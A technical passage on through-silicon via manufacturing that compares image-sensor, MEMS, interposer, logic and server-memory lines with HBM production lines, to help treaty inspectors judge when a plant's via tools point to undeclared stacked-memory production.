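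Radio-frequency devices are an exception, because resistance in the via weakens the signal. Atomica recommends its copper vias specifically for radio work. *A Study on the Thermomechanical Reliability Risks of Through-Silicon-Vias in Sensor Applications* also describes sensors in which the vias run through the circuit chip instead of the MEMS chip. That arrangement keeps the copper away from the moving parts, so a sensor maker could have a plausible reason to install most of the module.

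Wafer size is mostly a matter of habit and cost. EEJournal notes that mCube kept its accelerometer cheap by using an old process on equipment that had already paid for itself. Accelerometers don't require 200 mm wafers, but tools set up for that size cannot process the 300 mm wafers used for HBM. If a MEMS plant had a complete set of 300 mm via tools, the owner's explanation would deserve much closer checking.

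Most small and medium-sized companies buy their TSVs from suppliers, at high cost and with long delays, according to Ghanam and colleagues. A company might bring the work in-house for the purely commercial reason of avoiding those delays. Until it does, its products may contain many vias even though its own plant has no tools for filling or revealing them.

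## Which steps image-sensor lines have and which they lack

Image sensors are harder to tell apart from stacked memory than MEMS are. Sensor makers use copper vias in large volumes, often on 300 mm wafers, the same size used for HBM, and some camera chips contain a layer of DRAM. Plants that only package sensors usually leave their vias hollow, but those that stack sensor wafers have been filling vias with copper since 2013, so some of them probably run five of the six steps. Sensor lines usually lack the reveal step because they thin the wafer before making the vias.

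### Vias in the package

In October 2007, Toshiba announced that it would make camera chips smaller with TSVs etched from the back of the wafer (Garrou, 2017). Light has to reach the pixels through the front of the chip, so the manufacturer covers the front with glass and brings the electrical connections out through the back, where solder balls join the chip to a circuit board. Each via connects one contact pad near the edge of the chip to one ball. A chip needs only a few dozen vias, so there is room to make them wide.

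STMicroelectronics made sensors like this at its 300 mm fab in Crolles, France. *Integration Aspects of the Implementation of Through Silicon Vias (TSV)* (Thomas, Michailos and colleagues, 2010) describes the process. The vias measured 70 by 70 µm, presumably width by depth. The wafer was already thin and bonded to glass when work on the vias began. The line deposited a hard mask, opened it, and etched the via, then etched partway through the insulator beneath the wiring. It then deposited an oxide liner at under 200 °C and etched an opening in it for the metal contact.

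Wide, shallow holes can tolerate rougher walls. The scallops on the walls were 80 to 210 nm high, at least twice the height of those in the narrower vias that Chip Scale Review shows, but sputtered metal reaches the bottom much more easily. By the same geometry as before, the floor of a hole as deep as it is wide would collect about 20% as much metal as the open surface, compared with 0.25% in a via 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep. The liner withstood more than 8 million volts per centimetre, which would be 160 volts across a film 0.2 µm thick.

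A single SPTS platform, the Versalis fxP, handled every step from the hard mask to the opened contact. An inspector counting machines would find one machine for two steps of the TSV module, deep etch and liner. On such a line, the liner chamber adds no evidence beyond the etcher, because the manufacturer bought them together. The platform did not deposit barrier metal or copper, so the line needed other machines for those steps.

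Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Development of Reliable, High Performance WLCSP for BSI CMOS Image Sensor*, give a complete sequence for a car camera chip measuring 5.8 by 5.2 mm. They worked on 300 mm wafers, and one of them was at Huatian Technology, a packaging company in Kunshan, China. The steps were:

1. Build walls 40 µm high on a glass wafer and glue it permanently to the front of the sensor wafer.
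2. Grind the sensor wafer to 160 µm, then etch it to 150 µm to relieve the stress that grinding leaves.
3. Etch a sloping trench along the lines where the chips will be cut apart, then etch tapered vias from the trench down to the contact pads.
4. Deposit oxide at 180 °C as the first insulator.
5. Sputter 1.5 µm of aluminium on the back and remove it everywhere except behind the pixels, where it prevents ghost images.
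6. Spray on a polymer as the second insulator, and open both insulators at the bottom of each via.
7. Sputter 300 nm of titanium as the barrier and 500 nm of copper as the seed.
8. Plate the copper up to 3.5 µm.
9. Mask the copper tracks and dissolve the rest of the metal, then coat the tracks with 3 µm of nickel and 100 nm of gold.
10. Make shallow cuts between the chips, cover the back with a protective polymer, add solder balls and saw the chips apart.

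This process has a silicon etch, a liner, a barrier and seed, and copper plating, but most of these steps differ from the HBM versions. The etch cuts sideways as well as downwards, which tapers the vias, whereas the Bosch process keeps the walls straight. Zhou and colleagues considered vias 50 or 60 µm deep and about as wide at the bottom. A 3.5 µm copper film leaves most of each via empty, and the protective polymer flows into the space. As the polymer cools, it shrinks and pulls on the contact pad. In simulations of cooling from 125 °C to −40 °C, the stress on the pad rose by about 7% for every 5 µm added to the width of the bottom opening.

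The sequence has no polishing step because a wet etch can remove a thin copper film from between wide tracks. It has no reveal step because the wafer reaches its final thickness in the second step, before the vias exist. More than 98% of the packages worked, so the manufacturer had little reason to add either step.

The plant's purchase list would look more suspicious than its process. It would include a 300 mm wafer bonder, a grinder, a silicon etcher, a low-temperature oxide chamber, a sputtering machine for titanium and copper, and a copper plating tool. The number of vias would be much more informative. Each chip has 56 pads, and a 300 mm wafer has room for about 2,300 chips, so a wafer would carry at most about 130,000 vias, compared with an estimated 9 million for an HBM4 wafer.

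Some packages do have solid copper vias. *A Low-cost Through Via Interconnection for ISM WLP* (Yuan, Jeung and colleagues, 2008), from Samsung Electro-Mechanics, describes straight holes 50 µm wide, etched through wafers 100 µm thick, lined with 1 µm of oxide and filled with plated copper. Straight holes take up less of the wafer's surface than tapered ones. Plasma etching often damaged the thin aluminium pads at the bottom, so the team opened the insulator with a laser. They used 100 mm wafers, far smaller than those in HBM production. *3D Technology for Imaging Sensor at CEA-Leti* (Parès, 2015), a presentation from a French research institute, lists both copper linings and copper filling as options for via-last work, although the institute's standard product was a lining in holes 40 to 80 µm wide.

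An inspector could therefore expect hollow vias at a sensor packaging plant, but a filled via would not prove that the plant does other work. The absence of a reveal step is a more reliable sign of a sensor line because it follows from the order of the process steps.

The usual HBM process also does not require the extra etch that clears oxide from the pad in via-last processing. Rao and colleagues added a little oxygen to the plasma for this etch and removed oxide from the bottom of the hole 20% to 30% faster than from the upper corner. Regular use of such a recipe would be mild evidence that a line's vias are not meant for HBM.

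### Joining the pixel wafer to the logic wafer

A stacked sensor puts the pixels on one wafer and most of the circuits on another. According to Fontaine (2017), an analyst at TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, Sony sold the first one in 2013. Sony bonded the two wafers oxide to oxide and thinned the pixel wafer from the back to let light in. The bond carried no current, so Sony connected the wafers with pairs of copper-filled vias. In each pair, one via reached the pixel wafer's first metal layer, the other went deeper to an aluminium pad on the logic wafer, and a flat copper strap joined their tops.

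That process includes a silicon etch and copper filling. It almost certainly also includes a liner and a barrier and seed, which copper vias through silicon need, and polishing, without which a flat strap is hard to make. Leading manufacturers' sensor lines have therefore had copper filling for more than a decade. Stacked-sensor lines of this type, which have every step except reveal, are real examples of the innocent lines that would cause many false alarms under an "any five" rule.

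Other companies chose different structures and metals. OmniVision's first stacked sensors had a single wide via that touched pads on both wafers. Its later ones, made by TSMC, had narrower vias spaced about 4 µm centre to centre. Samsung used tungsten, so its vias needed no copper plating. *The State-of-the-Art of Smartphone Imagers* (Fontaine, 2019) reports that tungsten-filled vias were still Samsung's preferred choice.

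XMC, a company in Wuhan, made OmniVision's first stacked sensors. Patel and colleagues later identified XMC as the source of wafers for Huawei's HBM. It isn't clear how much of XMC's sensor equipment or experience went into its memory work, but the case suggests that treaty monitors should not remove a stacked-sensor plant from their list just because its current products are harmless.

Stacked-sensor vias are much shallower than HBM vias. Going by the scale on Sony's cross-section, the silicon in a back-illuminated sensor is only about 2.6 µm thick, a thickness that James (2017), also of TechInsights, calls normal for such chips. The deeper vias also pass through wiring layers, but are probably no more than about 10 µm deep. At the rate implied by the HBM-sized example, copper would fill a 10 µm via in about five minutes, so the plating logs could still be used to distinguish this process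 from one that fills holes 50 µm deep.

In 2016, Sony began replacing these vias with hybrid bonding. Each wafer has copper pads set into a layer of oxide, and a very fine polish leaves both materials almost level. When the manufacturer presses the wafers together, the oxide surfaces stick. Heating then makes the copper expand more than the oxide, so facing pads meet and fuse. Sony's first pads were 3 µm wide and 6 µm apart from centre to centre, and by 2019 Fontaine had found a Sony sensor with a spacing of 3.1 µm.

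The joints can be very reliable. Parès reports that 88.5% of test chains, each with 29,422 copper joints, conducted from end to end after two hours at 400 °C. If joints failed independently, about four in a million were bad.

A sensor line that uses hybrid bonding resembles a memory line in needing copper plating and polishing, and the polishing must be even finer than for vias. But the joint no longer needs the hole through the silicon, the oxide liner or the tall column of copper that a memory line makes, and the pads are shallow enough to make with ordinary damascene methods. Plating and polishing were already weak evidence of via-making, and they are weaker still in a plant that uses hybrid bonding.

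Some of the newest two-layer sensors go further. Image Sensors World's *IEDM Image Sensors Session Dec 10 (today!)* (2025) lists a sensor whose pixels are 0.7 µm apart and have parts on both layers. Its designers connected the layers with hybrid bonding alone, without deep contacts inside the pixels. Careful placement of the copper pads kept neighbouring pixels from interfering with each other.

Deep etchers would still be common in these plants. Sensor makers etch trenches between pixels to keep light and charge from leaking across, and some also etch trenches to store charge. One sensor reported at the same conference used capacitors built into silicon trenches to hold more than 8.6 million electrons per pixel. Such a capacitor needs a deep hole, an insulating film and a conductor, but it does not pass through the wafer.

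### Camera chips that contain DRAM

Sony's three-layer sensor of 2017 stacked a DRAM wafer between the pixels and the logic. The memory let the camera read its pixels faster than the chip could send the data out. It could capture all 19.3 million pixels in 1/120 of a second, which reduced the distortion of moving objects.

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017* reports that Sony bonded the DRAM wafer face to face with the logic wafer, thinned the DRAM to 3 µm, and made vias and wiring from its back. Sony then bonded the pixel wafer on top, thinned it, and made a second set of vias. The DRAM layer therefore has contacts on both faces, like an HBM core chip, but the process has no reveal step.

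The vias were at least 2.5 µm wide and 6.3 µm apart from centre to centre. About 20,000 connected the DRAM to the logic, and another 15,000 connected the DRAM to the pixels. Each chip had more vias than the HBM4 part that ServeTheHome describes. The pixel array covers about 29 mm². Even if the chip were twice that size, it would have about 350 vias per square millimetre between the DRAM and the logic, compared with about 140 in the HBM4 part. Counting vias would distinguish HBM from MEMS and from sensor packages, but not from this kind of sensor.

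The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Development of a pixel/DRAM/logic 3-layer stacked CMOS Image Sensor* reports that the DRAM maintained its characteristics when thinned to about 3 µm, far below the 20 µm at which Tanaka and colleagues saw retention drop. According to WikiChip Fuse, Sony tested 9,000 units and concluded that they met the product specification. Sony's result is hard to compare with Tanaka's because Sony set its own specification and a camera's temporary memory can probably tolerate more leakage than a computer's main memory.

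Samsung's version superficially resembled HBM more than Sony's did. In Fontaine's (2018) comparison of the two companies' Galaxy S9 sensors, Sony had bonded whole wafers, while Samsung had attached a separate 16.9 mm² DRAM chip to the back of the image processor. The memory was a standard phone type, joined with microbumps, according to Image Sensors World's *TechInsights Reviews Samsung Galaxy S9 3-Layer Stacked Sensors* (2018). Fontaine's 2019 survey adds that a narrow, deep via ran through the processor to its front side. An inspector at this line would find DRAM chips, microbumps and narrow, deep vias, but the vias would be in the processor, not the memory.

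A treaty that banned undeclared "stacked memory" without defining it would therefore cover some ordinary phone cameras. Capacity and speed distinguish the products much better than the presence of DRAM. Sony's chip held 1 gigabit, while each core chip in SK Hynix's 24-gigabyte, twelve-layer HBM3 stack holds 16 gigabits. If each pixel produced 12 bits, reading 120 full frames a second from Sony's sensor would require about 3.5 gigabytes per second. A stack of HBM4 delivers more than 400 times that bandwidth.

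### Vias through a thinned middle wafer

Newer three-layer sensors use the middle wafer for circuits instead of DRAM. *400x400 pixel stacked CIS HDR sensor for AR/VR applications* (2026), published in June by Brillnics, Meta and SesameAI, describes one for virtual- and augmented-reality devices. It is a digital pixel sensor, which converts light to numbers inside each pixel and so needs far more circuitry per pixel than an ordinary camera. It has 400 by 400 pixels, each 3.24 µm across, and its three layers are made with 45, 40 and 40 nm processes. Its dynamic range is 117 decibels, so the brightest signal it can record is about 700,000 times the faintest.

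Another design stacks three wafers to make pixels smaller. Image Sensors World describes a sensor with pixels only 0.43 µm apart, the smallest of its type. At that size, the same silicon has little room for the light-sensitive areas, the barriers between them and the transistors, and a third wafer provides more space. Each pixel holds 6,000 electrons, with a read noise of 1.5 electrons and a dark current (the charge that builds up without light) of 1.3 electrons per second. Copper contamination raises dark current in much the same way as it makes DRAM leak, so sensor makers have as much reason as memory makers to keep copper out of the silicon.

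Those figures measure the pixels and give little information about the connections behind them. But signals from the top wafer have to cross the middle one to reach the bottom, so a three-layer sensor needs conductors through its middle wafer, with contacts on both faces. The same requirement makes the reveal step necessary in an HBM core chip.

Sensor makers can avoid reveal by bonding first. Coudrain (2024), in slides from CEA-Leti, describes high-density vias made after the circuits are finished. The manufacturer bonds the wafer to a base wafer and thins it to 3–15 µm. The remaining silicon must vary in thickness by less than 1 µm, because the etcher then cuts vias under 2 µm wide through it. The manufacturer can line, fill and polish these vias like any others, then form pads for the next wafer on top. Because the two bonded wafers support each other, the manufacturer doesn't have to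 leave blind vias in thick silicon and expose their tips later.

Coudrain's largest example is 1 µm wide and 10 µm deep. It has the same 10:1 aspect ratio as an HBM via but less than 1% of the volume, so an inspector could not distinguish them by aspect ratio alone. In 2024 Coudrain still classed such vias as research, with uses including arrays of single-photon detectors, whereas via-middle had been industrially mature in DRAM stacks since 2013. The 2025 and 2026 sensors probably use vias of this general type, though perhaps not with these dimensions.

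A sensor can also need the whole TSV module. In 2015, CEA-Leti was working with STMicroelectronics on a two-layer sensor with vias 10 µm wide and 80 µm deep, connecting to solder bumps for the circuit board. CEA-Leti aimed to have the technology in production by 2017. The dimensions match one of the via-middle processes in Parès's presentation, and the 8:1 ratio exceeds the presentation's 5:1 limit for via-last. A via-middle version would need its vias exposed from the back, so a plant producing it would run all six steps, at dimensions not far from HBM's, without making any memory. Samsung's deep via through the image processor could be a commercial example, but only if Samsung made the via before thinning the wafer.

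The table compares the main designs. "Likely" marks steps that the structure implies.

| Design | Deep etch | Liner | Barrier and seed | Copper | Polishing | Reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive package | 50 or 60 µm, tapered | Oxide and polymer | Yes | Thin film, hollow via | None | None |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics package | 100 µm, straight | Oxide | Seed | Filled | Not stated | None |
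| Two-layer with copper vias | A few µm | Likely | Likely | Filled | Likely | None |
| Two-layer with hybrid bonding only | None for the joint | None for the joint | For pads | Shallow pads | Very fine | None |
| Sony sensor with DRAM | A few µm | Likely | Likely | Likely filled | Likely | None |
| Vias through a bonded middle wafer | 3 to 15 µm | Likely | Likely | Likely filled | Likely | None |
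| CEA-Leti's 2015 plan | 80 µm | Likely | Likely | Likely filled | Likely | Likely |

### Whether the difference is shrinking

Many plants that stack sensor wafers now fill vias with copper and polish them as memory lines do, although hybrid bonding has since removed the need for some vias. In packaging, sensor lines still differ greatly from memory lines in these steps. Sensor makers, who bond and thin the wafers before making the vias, have had little reason to adopt the reveal step. Memory developers are experimenting with the same order.

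Sony and imec presented an example in June 2026, reported in Silicon Semiconductor's *Sony and imec unveil high-density backside connectivity module* (2026). They finish the transistors and wiring, bond the wafer, thin it, and then make vias from the back. An insulating layer forms only where a via overlaps the active part of the chip, so the via can be wider without causing a short circuit. The vias are 50% wider at both ends than comparable via-middle ones and have a third of their resistance. They can pass through up to 500 nm of silicon, which imec's Zsolt Tokei says would suit DRAM because it uses a relatively thick layer of silicon at the back of the wafer.

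SAIMEMORY's planned memory also avoids the reveal step by bonding its wafers first. Makers of flash memory, which keeps data without power, are moving towards wafer stacking too. Kioxia has bonded two wafers of memory cells together, according to the VLSI Symposium. If DRAM makers adopt these methods in volume, the missing reveal step will no longer distinguish sensors from memory, even though sensor lines will have changed little.

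For now, HBM vias combine a width and depth that are unusual in image sensors. Package vias are deep enough but about ten times too wide, and the narrower vias inside stacked sensors are usually less than 15 µm deep. A recipe for holes 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep would therefore need an explanation at a sensor plant, though a design like CEA-Leti's might be the reason for it. A stacked-sensor plant would already have the 300 mm wafer bonders, thinning tools and copper polishers to make such vias for HBM, but it would have to develop a longer etch, a plating process for much taller copper columns and a way to expose the tips from the back.

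## Lines that run the whole sequence for other products

Sensor makers rarely need all six steps, but makers of several other products do. Silicon interposers, processors with extra cache stacked on them, and some radio and sensor packages contain copper vias that the manufacturer fills from the front and exposes from the back. The complete TSV module therefore shows that a plant makes dense copper vias, but an inspector still has to rule out these other products to show that the plant stacks memory.

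### Silicon interposers

*Redistribution Layers (RDLs) for 2.5D/3D IC Integration*, by Lau, Tzeng and colleagues, describes an interposer they made on 300 mm wafers at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). Its vias were about 10 µm wide and 105 µm deep, almost the same aspect ratio as in HBM. They used all six steps in the same order as HBM makers, including the separate etch that exposes the via tips before the final polish.

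Vias in memory now differ in size from those in other products, but they did not always. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) describes an X-rayed stack of HBM2, an earlier generation, taken from a graphics card. Its vias were about 10 µm wide, the same as ITRI's, and its DRAM chips were about 75 µm thick. Interposers can also be as thin as memory chips. TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* lists one from 2012 that was 50 µm thick.

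Some interposer lines leave steps out. In *Through Silicon Via (TSV) for Silicon Package Via Bridge Approach*, Lamy, Joblot and colleagues used a much thicker interposer, with holes 60 µm wide and 180 µm deep. They plated only part of each hole, which shortened the plating and made polishing unnecessary. Other plants split the work. Amkor, for example, exposes vias that a foundry has made. JCET, a Chinese packaging company, offers both interposer fabrication and via reveal, so it may run the whole module itself.

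Interposers are made in very large volumes. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, joins those processors to HBM with a packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which it has run in volume since 2012. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays an estimate that TSMC's CoWoS capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, with packaging firms adding another 50,000 to 60,000. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month at TSMC alone in 2027.

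Not all of these wafers contain silicon vias. One version of CoWoS uses an organic interposer, and another replaces the large silicon slab with small silicon bridges between chips. Intel's older bridges had no vias, but its new EMIB-T bridges have them so that current can flow straight up through the bridge instead of around it. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, report Intel's claim that this cuts the voltage drop by 68% to 80%. They expect Google to use these bridges in a future AI processor.

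The number of sites matters more to an inspector than the number of wafers. In *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, 赵 counts six areas of Taiwan where TSMC has advanced packaging plants and describes plans for two more plants in Arizona with Amkor. Some of those plants may never expose a via. But there are only three large HBM makers, so an inspector who found the full module at a randomly chosen site could easily be looking at an interposer line.

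Finding an interposer line would not be evidence of memory stacking, but it might still be useful. Koopmanschap and Barten treat advanced packaging as a separate bottleneck in the supply of AI chips, and their proposed regime would track every new chip through packaging. Interposers also have other uses. According to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, TSMC's first interposers mainly carried large programmable logic chips.

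### Processors with cache stacked on them

AMD sells processors with an extra SRAM chip on top as cache. When AMD showed a prototype in 2021, TechInsights examined a processor already on sale and found that AMD had reserved places for the vias. Semiconductor Digest reports an estimated via width of 2.5 µm and about 23,000 vias per processor chip. A separate count from a photograph gave 24,070. The HBM4 part described earlier has more than 20,000, so the number of vias per chip would not distinguish the two products.

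TechInsights concluded that the vias were via-middle. *2nd Generation 3D V-Cache Enablement* (2024) describes AMD's second generation, in which the processor lies face down and the cache sits on its back. The manufacturer almost certainly has to expose the vias to connect the two, which would complete the six steps. Semiconductor Digest estimated that the processor chip is 25 to 50 µm thick, but the estimate assumes an aspect ratio of 10:1 to 20:1.

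Logic makers were working at these dimensions well before AMD's product. Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2015) made via-middle vias 3 µm wide and 50 µm deep because narrower vias put less stress on nearby transistors. Their aspect ratio of nearly 17:1 was well above that of HBM.

TSMC said in its 2024 annual report that it had this kind of chip stacking in production. According to 赵, TSMC plans to expand stacking capacity by more than 90% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would be about a 25-fold increase. Leading logic makers are also developing much smaller vias to bring power in through the back of the chip. Imec's are under 1 µm wide and 5 µm deep, according to Semiconductor Engineering. In some designs, the manufacturer makes the contact from the front and polishes the back until the contact is exposed, so a line for the newest processors may include a smaller-scale version of the reveal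 step.

An inspector should be careful about accepting "we only make logic" as an explanation, because the bottom chip of an HBM stack is increasingly a logic chip. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* describes base chips made by TSMC, including a version on its 3 nm process. In the custom HBM that Ahmad and colleagues describe, only the base chip changes, not the DRAM chips. A logic fab could therefore run the TSV module for an undeclared memory stack without handling a DRAM wafer.

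### Radio, power and sensor packages, and research lines

Vias for radio, power and sensor packages are usually wider than those for stacked memory. Developers have put copper vias 13 µm wide and 100 µm deep into ordinary 0.18 µm circuit wafers for such packages, using all six steps in via-middle order. The wafers need no advanced transistors, so an old fab can make them.

Atomica, an American MEMS foundry, sells wafers with copper-filled vias as a starting material for interposers. Its listed process runs from the deep etch to polishing, and customers can also order back-side polishing, insulation and metal. Atomica can therefore probably supply the complete module, at least for vias up to 60 µm wide and 250 µm deep on 150 and 200 mm wafers. It lists a resistance below 0.01 ohms per via, which is attractive for radio work. Delivery takes 6 to 10 weeks, depending on quantity and customisation,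 which suggests that Atomica makes the wafers in custom batches.

Research lines are harder to classify because they make a variety of products. Fraunhofer IZM, a German institute, advertises via-making on 200 and 300 mm wafers, from the etch to the contacts on the back (*interposer wafer*). Its smallest standard via is 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep, the same size as the worked example for memory. One of its test wafers included a design study for DRAM with a wide data connection. CEA-Leti began with vias for image sensors in 2006 and moved on to memory stacked on logic, then interposers, as its researchers recount in Chip Scale Review (2024). A country could learn to stack memory on lines like these, but they are built for experiments, and production volume would be the first thing to check.

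### Server memory that is stacked but is not HBM

Some ordinary server modules contain stacked DRAM. Micron (2026) announced in May that it was sampling a 256-gigabyte DDR5 module with several DRAM chips stacked and joined by TSVs. DIGITIMES describes an older 128-gigabyte module from Samsung, which planned to extend its use of TSVs from server modules to HBM.

A line making these modules does stack memory, so whether finding it counts as a false alarm depends on what the treaty restricts. At Micron's top speed of 9,200 megatransfers per second, the module's 64 data wires carry about 74 gigabytes per second, less than a twentieth of what one HBM4 stack delivers. A limit on bandwidth would therefore not cover these modules, but a ban on "stacked DRAM" would, and the same is true of camera chips that contain DRAM.

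Manufacturers also avoid stacking when they can. AnandTech's *Micron Introduces 128 GB DDR5-8000 RDIMMs with Monolithic 32 Gb Die* reports that Micron built a 128-gigabyte module from larger single chips instead of stacks, and claimed up to 24% better energy efficiency than rivals' stacked versions. Stacked server memory is therefore probably limited to the largest modules, but it still gives a DRAM maker a lawful reason to own the equipment for the full through-silicon via sequence.

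### What separates memory from the rest

Via dimensions are a poor way to tell these products apart. For HBM2 and the AMD processor, the via depth in the table is the thickness of the chip.

| Product | Via width | Via depth |
|---|---|---|
| Current HBM core chip | About 5 µm or less | About 30 to 50 µm |
| HBM2 core chip | 10 µm | 75 µm |
| ITRI interposer | 10 µm | 105 µm |
| AMD processor with stacked cache | About 2.5 µm | 25 to 50 µm, estimated |
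| Zhang and colleagues' logic wafer | 3 µm | 50 µm |
| Circuit wafer for radio, power or sensors | 13 µm | 100 µm |
| Fraunhofer IZM's smallest standard via | 5 µm | 50 µm |

The best evidence lies outside the six steps, starting with the type of wafer that goes into the module. If the module takes in DRAM wafers, then interposers and stacked logic are no longer plausible explanations for that part of the plant's work. Stacked server memory and camera chips with a DRAM layer remain plausible, though Sony's version of these chips has no reveal step.

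Bumps on both faces are much weaker evidence of memory stacking, even though HBM makers put them on most of their wafers. Amkor also puts bumps or pads on both faces of its interposers and offers a spacing of 40 µm, almost the same as Patel and colleagues give for HBM. A search for bumps would also miss a memory maker that had switched to hybrid bonding.

The pattern of bumping could be more useful for distinguishing memory stacking from interposer production. The top chip in a stack needs neither vias nor bumps on its back, so about one DRAM wafer in twelve should skip the module when a plant makes twelve-high stacks, or one in eight when it makes eight-high stacks. Interposer makers have no reason to divide their wafers this way. The pattern may not hold for every memory product, because the X-ray images of the HBM2 stack showed vias in its top DRAM chip too.

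Memory makers also stack many copies of the same chip, whereas an interposer carries different chips side by side and AMD's prototype had a single layer of cache on the processor. The wafers look different even before stacking. By a standard estimate, a 300 mm wafer holds about 450 chips the size of the HBM4 part, but only about 30 of the 43 by 34 mm interposers that Amkor lists.

Stacking requires bonding machines, but interposer lines also use them to attach processors and finished HBM stacks, so the sequence of work on a machine is better evidence than its presence. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer in turn, so a twelve-high stack needs a dozen bonds in one spot. SK Hynix joins all the layers in one heating step, so its bonding logs would show repeated placement but not repeated heating. The Korean toolmaker Hanmi had a near monopoly on the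 presses used for HBM in 2025, so one of its machines is stronger evidence of stacking than a general-purpose chip bonder.

Repeated bonding can also take place without real memory. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes silicon chips made to represent the memory and logic in HBM. The researchers thinned the wafers to 50 µm and stacked the chips by heat and pressure to create samples with hidden defects for testing an X-ray method. From the bonding records alone, this work would have looked like small-scale HBM production.

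Electrical testing would settle that case, because a dummy chip has no memory cells to test. ServeTheHome shows that SK Hynix tests the base and core wafers before stacking and the complete stacks afterwards. Memory testers at the end of a line that also has the TSV module would be strong evidence of stacked DRAM, but they would not distinguish HBM from stacked server memory. To tell them apart, an inspector would need the chip design, especially the number of data connections, which is 2,048 in an HBM4 stack.

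### Why the module says most at a DRAM plant

A DRAM plant already has the wafers and testers for ordinary products and mainly lacks the via tools. Patel and colleagues call these tools the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. Wu (2024) of TrendForce similarly traced worries about an HBM oversupply to the expansion of TSV capacity.

The same set of machines is therefore stronger evidence of memory stacking at some sites than at others. An inspector would expect to find it at a TSMC packaging site. At a DRAM plant that has declared only laptop and phone memory, there are few explanations for it. The owner might be making stacked server modules, running a development project or preparing to make HBM. All of these involve stacking memory or learning to do so, and an inspector could ask to see the modules or the project's records.

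This is harder at companies with several businesses. Samsung makes DRAM, image sensors and logic chips, and Ahmad and colleagues describe an eight-layer silicon interposer that Samsung has designed for HBM4E. An inspector there would have to follow the wafers from the DRAM line to the via tools, because finding both on the same campus would be weak evidence of memory stacking.

A DRAM plant with the full module may also be unable to make HBM in quantity. Patel and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that CXMT's TSV capacity would match that of Micron, a leading HBM maker, by the end of that year. But in late October 2026, CXMT had still not begun even limited production of HBM3E. If the prediction was right, CXMT had Micron's TSV capacity for most of a year but produced far less HBM. An inspector who estimated its production from its via tools would then have greatly overestimated the number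 of stacks, but would have correctly inferred that the company was trying to make HBM.

### The six steps compared

In the table below, "other form" means the line does similar work with different materials or at a very different scale. The interposer row describes the ITRI process, and the memory row describes the usual via-middle process.

The MEMS row describes polysilicon vias that pass through a cap wafer. Silex's vias also need no reveal, and *High Density Through Silicon Via (TSV)* (Rimskog and Bauer, 2008) gives a wafer thickness limit of 600 µm. Atomica's copper line and a sensor line built to CEA-Leti's 2015 plan would both look much more like the interposer row.

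| Line | Deep etch | Liner | Barrier and seed | Copper plating | Polishing | Reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stacks | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Silicon interposers | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Image sensors, hollow package vias | Other form | Other form | Present | Other form | Absent | Absent |
| Image sensors, copper-filled vias | Other form | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
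| Image sensors, hybrid bonding only | Other form | Absent | Other form | Other form | Other form | Absent |
| MEMS, polysilicon vias | Present | Other form | Absent | Absent | Other form | Absent |

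## Whether the steps must be in one place, and whether all are needed

A core wafer for HBM normally goes through all six steps, but not always in one building or even one country. A few developers are working on stacked memory that skips a step. An inspector who looks for the complete TSV module at one site is therefore assuming, sometimes wrongly, that the steps are all done in one place and that stacked memory needs every one of them.

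### What counts as one place

Co-location means all the steps take place within one stated boundary, which can be narrow enough to exclude the HBM makers themselves or broad enough to include almost any large chip company.

| Boundary | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Room | Fabs usually keep copper tools apart from those that work on bare transistors |
| Building | Wafer fabs and packaging plants are often separate buildings |
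| Campus | Unrelated product lines can share a campus |
| Company | A company may have plants on several continents, or leave some steps to a partner |
| Flow of wafers | The inspector needs access to every site on the route |

A flow of wafers is the route a batch takes from the first via etch to the finished stack, regardless of who owns the buildings along the way. It is the only boundary in the table that follows the product. The company boundary is especially loose. Micron's *corporate profile*, for example, lists eleven manufacturing locations, from Idaho to Singapore.

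### Where the wafer fab hands over

In SK Hynix's description of its via-middle process, the wafer fab does everything from the etch to the polish, then adds the rest of the wiring. The packaging side forms solder bumps on the front, glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds the back, forms more bumps there, saws the wafer into chips and stacks them. The fab therefore does five of the six steps, leaving the reveal to packaging.

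The same handover takes place between two companies when a foundry makes the vias and Amkor then thins the wafers, usually to 100 µm or less. Amkor calls its stage "middle-end-of-line" because it falls between wafer fabrication and assembly. An Amkor tutorial, Lee (2012), already listed via reveal, passivation and plating as wafer finishing, so the division is an old one. Amkor does this work for interposers, and the closest known equivalent in memory is the split between XMC and SJSemi in Huawei's supply chain.

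Sources differ on where front-end work ends and packaging begins. Patel and colleagues count the reveal and the bumping as front-end work, and only stacking and later steps as packaging. Company organisation is also an unreliable guide to where the steps are done. In 2023, the SK Hynix group responsible for developing TSVs, mass-producing them and managing their yield belonged to the packaging and test division, according to DIGITIMES, although the vias are made in the fab. An inspector who reads "front end" in a declaration therefore still has to ask which building contains the reveal etcher.

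### How the three producers arrange their sites

All three large HBM makers are expanding, and their announcements show how far apart their fabs and packaging plants can be. The table lists only some of the sites.

| Company | Fab adding HBM capacity | HBM packaging |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Cheongju (M15X) | South Korea now, Indiana from 2029 |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek (P4) | Cheonan now, Onyang from 2028 |
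| Micron | Hiroshima | Singapore from early 2027 |

The two Korean fabs come from 권 (2026), in *마이크론, HBM4 증설 속 대만 신공장 차질…삼성·SK 추격 변수*.

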